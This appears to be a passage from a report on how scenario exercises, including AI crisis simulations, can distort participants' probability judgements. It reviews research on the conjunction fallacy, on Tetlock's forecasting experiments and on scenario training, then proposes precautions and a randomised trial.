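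## What scenario exercises do to participants' judgement

If-then results like these are useful only if officials keep the condition separate from what they expect to happen. An official who spends an afternoon fighting simulated rogue AI agents may leave thinking such an attack more likely, even though the exercise provided no evidence about AI. Advocates of conditional exercises usually assume that people can explore a scenario without coming to believe it. Psychologists have tested versions of that assumption since the early 1980s and found that it holds only partly.

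### Why a detailed story seems likelier

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman ran an experiment on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance of a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second.

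The second figure can't be right if the first one is, because every future with both events is also a future with a suspension. Rating a combination of events as likelier than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy. In symbols, with x for the invasion and Y for the suspension,

P(x and Y) = P(Y | x) · P(x), which is never more than P(Y).

Suppose an invasion has a 1% chance and would lead to a suspension 40% of the time. The chance of both is 0.4%. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people naturally ask how likely the effect is given the cause, here 40%, and that this larger number raises their estimate of the chance of both. Players in a scenario exercise spend hours thinking about how likely an outcome is given the scenario, P(Y | x), so they could easily make this mistake.

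Long stories are especially risky because each added step makes them easier to follow but less likely to come true. If a story about AI has five steps, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

*Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay about the experiment, responds to the objection that people read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion". It points out that they had no reason to, since each group saw only one of the statements. A better objection is that the story reminded the second group of Poland. Some analysts in the first group may have forgotten about it, in which case 0.14% was too low and the story helped. But people also make the error when they see both statements. In another of the psychologists' studies, 103 physicians ranked symptoms by how likely a patient was to have them. In the direct comparisons,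 an average of 91% ranked an unlikely symptom together with a typical one as more likely than the unlikely symptom alone.

### Energy storylines

In 2008 Granger Morgan and David Keith used this research to criticize the scenarios that energy and climate planners write. These were usually detailed storylines without probabilities, and planners hoped they would make people consider a wider range of futures. Morgan and Keith argued that they more often narrow that range. Detail makes a storyline seem more probable and makes it harder to think of other ways to reach the same outcome. After reading a story in which emissions soar because poor countries burn coal, people may not consider other reasons emissions could soar.

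People tend to give ranges that are too narrow when they estimate quantities, even without a story. The Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making's *Methods to Address Uncertainty in Forecasting Future Values* (2013), the background notes for a workshop, summarises experiments in which people gave ranges for quantities such as the length of the Panama Canal. The true value should have fallen outside their 98% ranges 2% of the time, but it did so between 5% and 50% of the time, depending on the study.

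Morgan and Keith's case is an inference from laboratory research and the poor record of energy projections, not the result of a trial in which some planners read storylines and others didn't. The workshop's organisers asked whether Morgan and Keith's concerns about scenarios were overblown.

### Canada and Japan

Philip Tetlock, whose later work on forecasting tournaments led to the idea of question clusters, spent two decades collecting predictions from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics. In his 2005 book, he describes giving experts scenario exercises like those that consultants sell, one on whether Canada would break up and one on the Japanese economy. The experts imagined several ways each situation could develop and gave probabilities for the possible outcomes.

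Before the exercise, the probabilities added up to about 100%, as they must when exactly one outcome will happen. Afterwards, participants judged every outcome more likely, and the average total for Canada was 158%, according to Econlib (2006), an economics website. LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review, *Expert Political Judgment*, adds that the effect was larger when scenarios were more detailed and when they described change rather than things staying the same.

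Tetlock divides experts into hedgehogs, who interpret the world through one big theory, and foxes, who draw on many ideas and tolerate doubt. Foxes usually forecast better. But Tschoegl and Armstrong's (2007) *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* reports that he could push more foxes than hedgehogs into giving scenarios probabilities that added up to more than one. Foxes who specialised in the subject did worst. Hedgehogs dismissed the odd scenarios and so didn't inflate their probabilities. This is a concern for AI exercises because their organisers presumably look for open-minded people who know the subject.

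Morgan and Keith expected scenarios to make people consider too few possibilities, while Tetlock's experts took too many too seriously. The same mechanism could explain both, because people find a future more credible once it has been described and easily forget futures that haven't been. They neglect other possibilities when given only one or two storylines, and overestimate the likelihood of every item when given a long list.

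Asking people to make their probabilities add up to 100% doesn't necessarily undo the distortion caused by a scenario exercise. Suppose a group of officials gives these probabilities for AI progress before and after an exercise. The numbers are invented, but the second column adds up to the total Tetlock found for Canada.

| | Before | After | After, scaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 40% | 45% | 28% |
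| Moderate progress | 45% | 58% | 37% |
| Rapid progress | 15% | 55% | 35% |
| Total | 100% | 158% | 100% |

When Tetlock pointed out the error, hedgehogs tended to go back to their original figures, like those in the first column. Foxes moved towards the proportions they had reached during the exercise, as in the last column. The figures in that column are coherent, but the chance of rapid progress is more than double that in the first. A measure that breaks even at a 25% chance of rapid progress would have looked like a waste of money before the exercise and a good investment after it.

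Econlib reports that the experts' forecasts got worse because they had raised the probabilities of events that didn't happen. LeCompte calls the evidence limited, which seems fairer. Canada stayed together, so anyone who came to think a break-up more likely was bound to score worse. Had Tetlock run the same exercise on the Soviet Union in 1988, it might have made the experts more accurate. AI may be closer to the Soviet case, since forecasters underestimated progress on AI tests between 2021 and 2023. An exercise that makes rapid change seem more likely could then correct an error, but only by luck, because it would push people the same way if progress were about to stall.

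### Wider ranges and better forecasts

Other researchers have found benefits. Paul Schoemaker reported in the 1990s that people who worked through scenarios gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities, which suggests less overconfidence. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf later found that scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently depending on whether the same option is described as a gain or a loss. Abdelwahed and colleagues, who automate scenario writing, say the evidence that scenario planning counters bias is mixed.

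Neither of these benefits is the same as greater accuracy. Most people's ranges are too narrow, so widening them usually helps, but a range for the arrival of AGI that runs from next year to 2300 is useless. Schoemaker's benefit and Tetlock's harm may be the same change, measured differently. If an official's 90% range for AGI widens from 2032–2060 to 2028–2080 after an exercise, the official has become less confident but has also put more probability on 2028. Judging whether that was an improvement requires knowing the outcomes.

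*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar, Tetlock and colleagues, 2014) reports the best test that scored forecasts against outcomes. In the tournament's first year, the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 people to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. In the scenario course, people learned to generate new futures, consider more possibilities and draw decision trees. In the probability course, they learned to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates.

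The forecasters then answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The researchers used the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and what happened. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't, so lower is better. These are the average scores of people who worked alone:

| Training | Question's first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
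|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Scenarios | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Over the whole year, including people who worked in teams, people with scenario training were more accurate than people with no training, and those with probability training were more accurate still. Both differences were statistically significant. In the second year, the researchers kept only the probability course.

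This is evidence that thinking about scenarios can go together with better forecasts, but the course wasn't a scenario exercise, since nobody played a role or spent hours on one story. The instructors also warned people against predicting too much change and against giving probabilities that add up to more than one, the two errors Tetlock had seen in his earlier experiments, and the gain could have come from those warnings. The questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, whereas most AI exercises deal with events years away.

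Forecasting has its own problems as an alternative to scenario exercises. *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events* covers expert judgement, statistical models and prediction markets, and finds fundamental weaknesses in all of them. It concludes that scenario planning is also problematic for rare events.

### What AI players report

There is much less evidence from AI exercises, and much of it comes from players' own accounts. Adler's article, *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, is one such account. It is good evidence that the session impressed him, and organisers can learn from such accounts which parts of a game people remember.

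Self-reports are poor evidence of how much a belief changed. LeCompte notes that Tetlock's experts remembered their own past forecasts as more accurate than they had been. A player who says "I used to put this at 5%" may also be misremembering, and the true figure could have been higher or lower. The people who write articles about an exercise are probably also those it affected most. Even an accurate before-and-after survey would leave the cause unclear, because players spend the session with well-informed colleagues and might have changed their minds just as much by talking to them without the exercise. Most importantly, players can feel that they have learned a lot even when their beliefs have become less accurate.

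Organisers could reply that they want participants to believe the scenario to some degree. Shell's 1972 scenarios changed little behaviour at first, and a duller presentation would hardly have helped. I find this persuasive when people are ignoring a danger, but it implies that the exercise works partly by changing what people expect. Organisers who want that effect can't also present the exercise as neutral about how likely the scenario is.

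### Precautions for organisers

Tetlock noticed the 158% total only because he had asked for numbers. When an exercise bans probabilities, players can still inflate them, but nobody can see it. The easiest precaution is for each player to write down probabilities privately before the briefing and again afterwards. The list should cover every outcome, including "something else", and add up to 100%. Players whose numbers have changed can then ask what they learned that justifies the change. If their only reason is that the crisis felt real, they should probably go back to their first numbers.

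Later research found that people make the conjunction error much less often when they think in frequencies rather than probabilities. An organiser could ask, "Out of 100 futures like ours, in how many does AI do most office work by 2030?" and then ask in how many of those a crisis follows. A player who answers 20 and then 5 can see that the 5 futures are among the 20.

Organisers should also run contrasting scenarios. Officials who play a world of rapid AI progress should spend as long in one where progress is slow, with equally vivid characters and events. The two won't balance perfectly, since scenarios of change gain more credibility than scenarios of continuity. To address Morgan and Keith's objection, organisers can ask players for two other routes to the same ending. Adding scenarios can inflate the probability estimates for all of them, so the 100% limit on the total matters more as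 the list gets longer.

Labelling the results as conditional is necessary but weak. The Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making observes that many users of energy projections, like users of population projections, promptly drop the cautionary language. A disclaimer on the cover is easier to drop than a condition that is part of the finding, as in "if capability doubles every 3 months, shutdown switches ordered today arrive too late".

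When a decision does need probabilities, they can come from people who haven't played the game, because forecasters who had just played it would be a poor check on it. In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a method from RAND and Metaculus, organisers feed forecasters' probabilities and reasons back into the scenarios, and re-examine the scenarios when events contradict a key assumption.

### A trial of scenario exercises

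Researchers could settle much of this with a randomised trial. They would assign groups of 12 people to one of three afternoon sessions of equal length. The first set of groups would read and discuss a factual briefing on AI. The other two sets would get the same facts, but the second would play a scenario of rapid progress and the third would divide the time between a rapid and a slow scenario. Everyone would give probabilities beforehand, immediately afterwards and three months later.

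The questions should include the long-range outcomes in the scenarios, to test whether participants' beliefs change and whether they remain consistent. They should also include several dozen events that will be settled within a year, such as whether an AI system passes a named test or unemployment rises above a given rate. Researchers need many events, on different subjects, so that one surprise like Canada's survival can't determine the result.

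With 16 groups for each kind of afternoon, the trial would take 48 sessions and 576 people. That should be enough to detect an effect as large as Tetlock's, but probably not modest changes in accuracy, because players in one room influence one another and don't count as 12 independent people. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that less than an hour of training against biases improved accuracy by 6 to 11%. Detecting an effect of that size would probably require an online version in which more than a thousand people play separately.

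If players of the rapid scenario ended up with the same probabilities as people who had only read the briefing, the planners would be right to assume that the exercise does not change players' forecasts. If players' probabilities for rapid progress rose and their forecasts got worse, organisers would have to treat the change in belief as a side effect and control it. If the forecasts improved instead, organisers would have a good reason to keep running the exercise, but they could no longer claim that it has no effect on forecasts.
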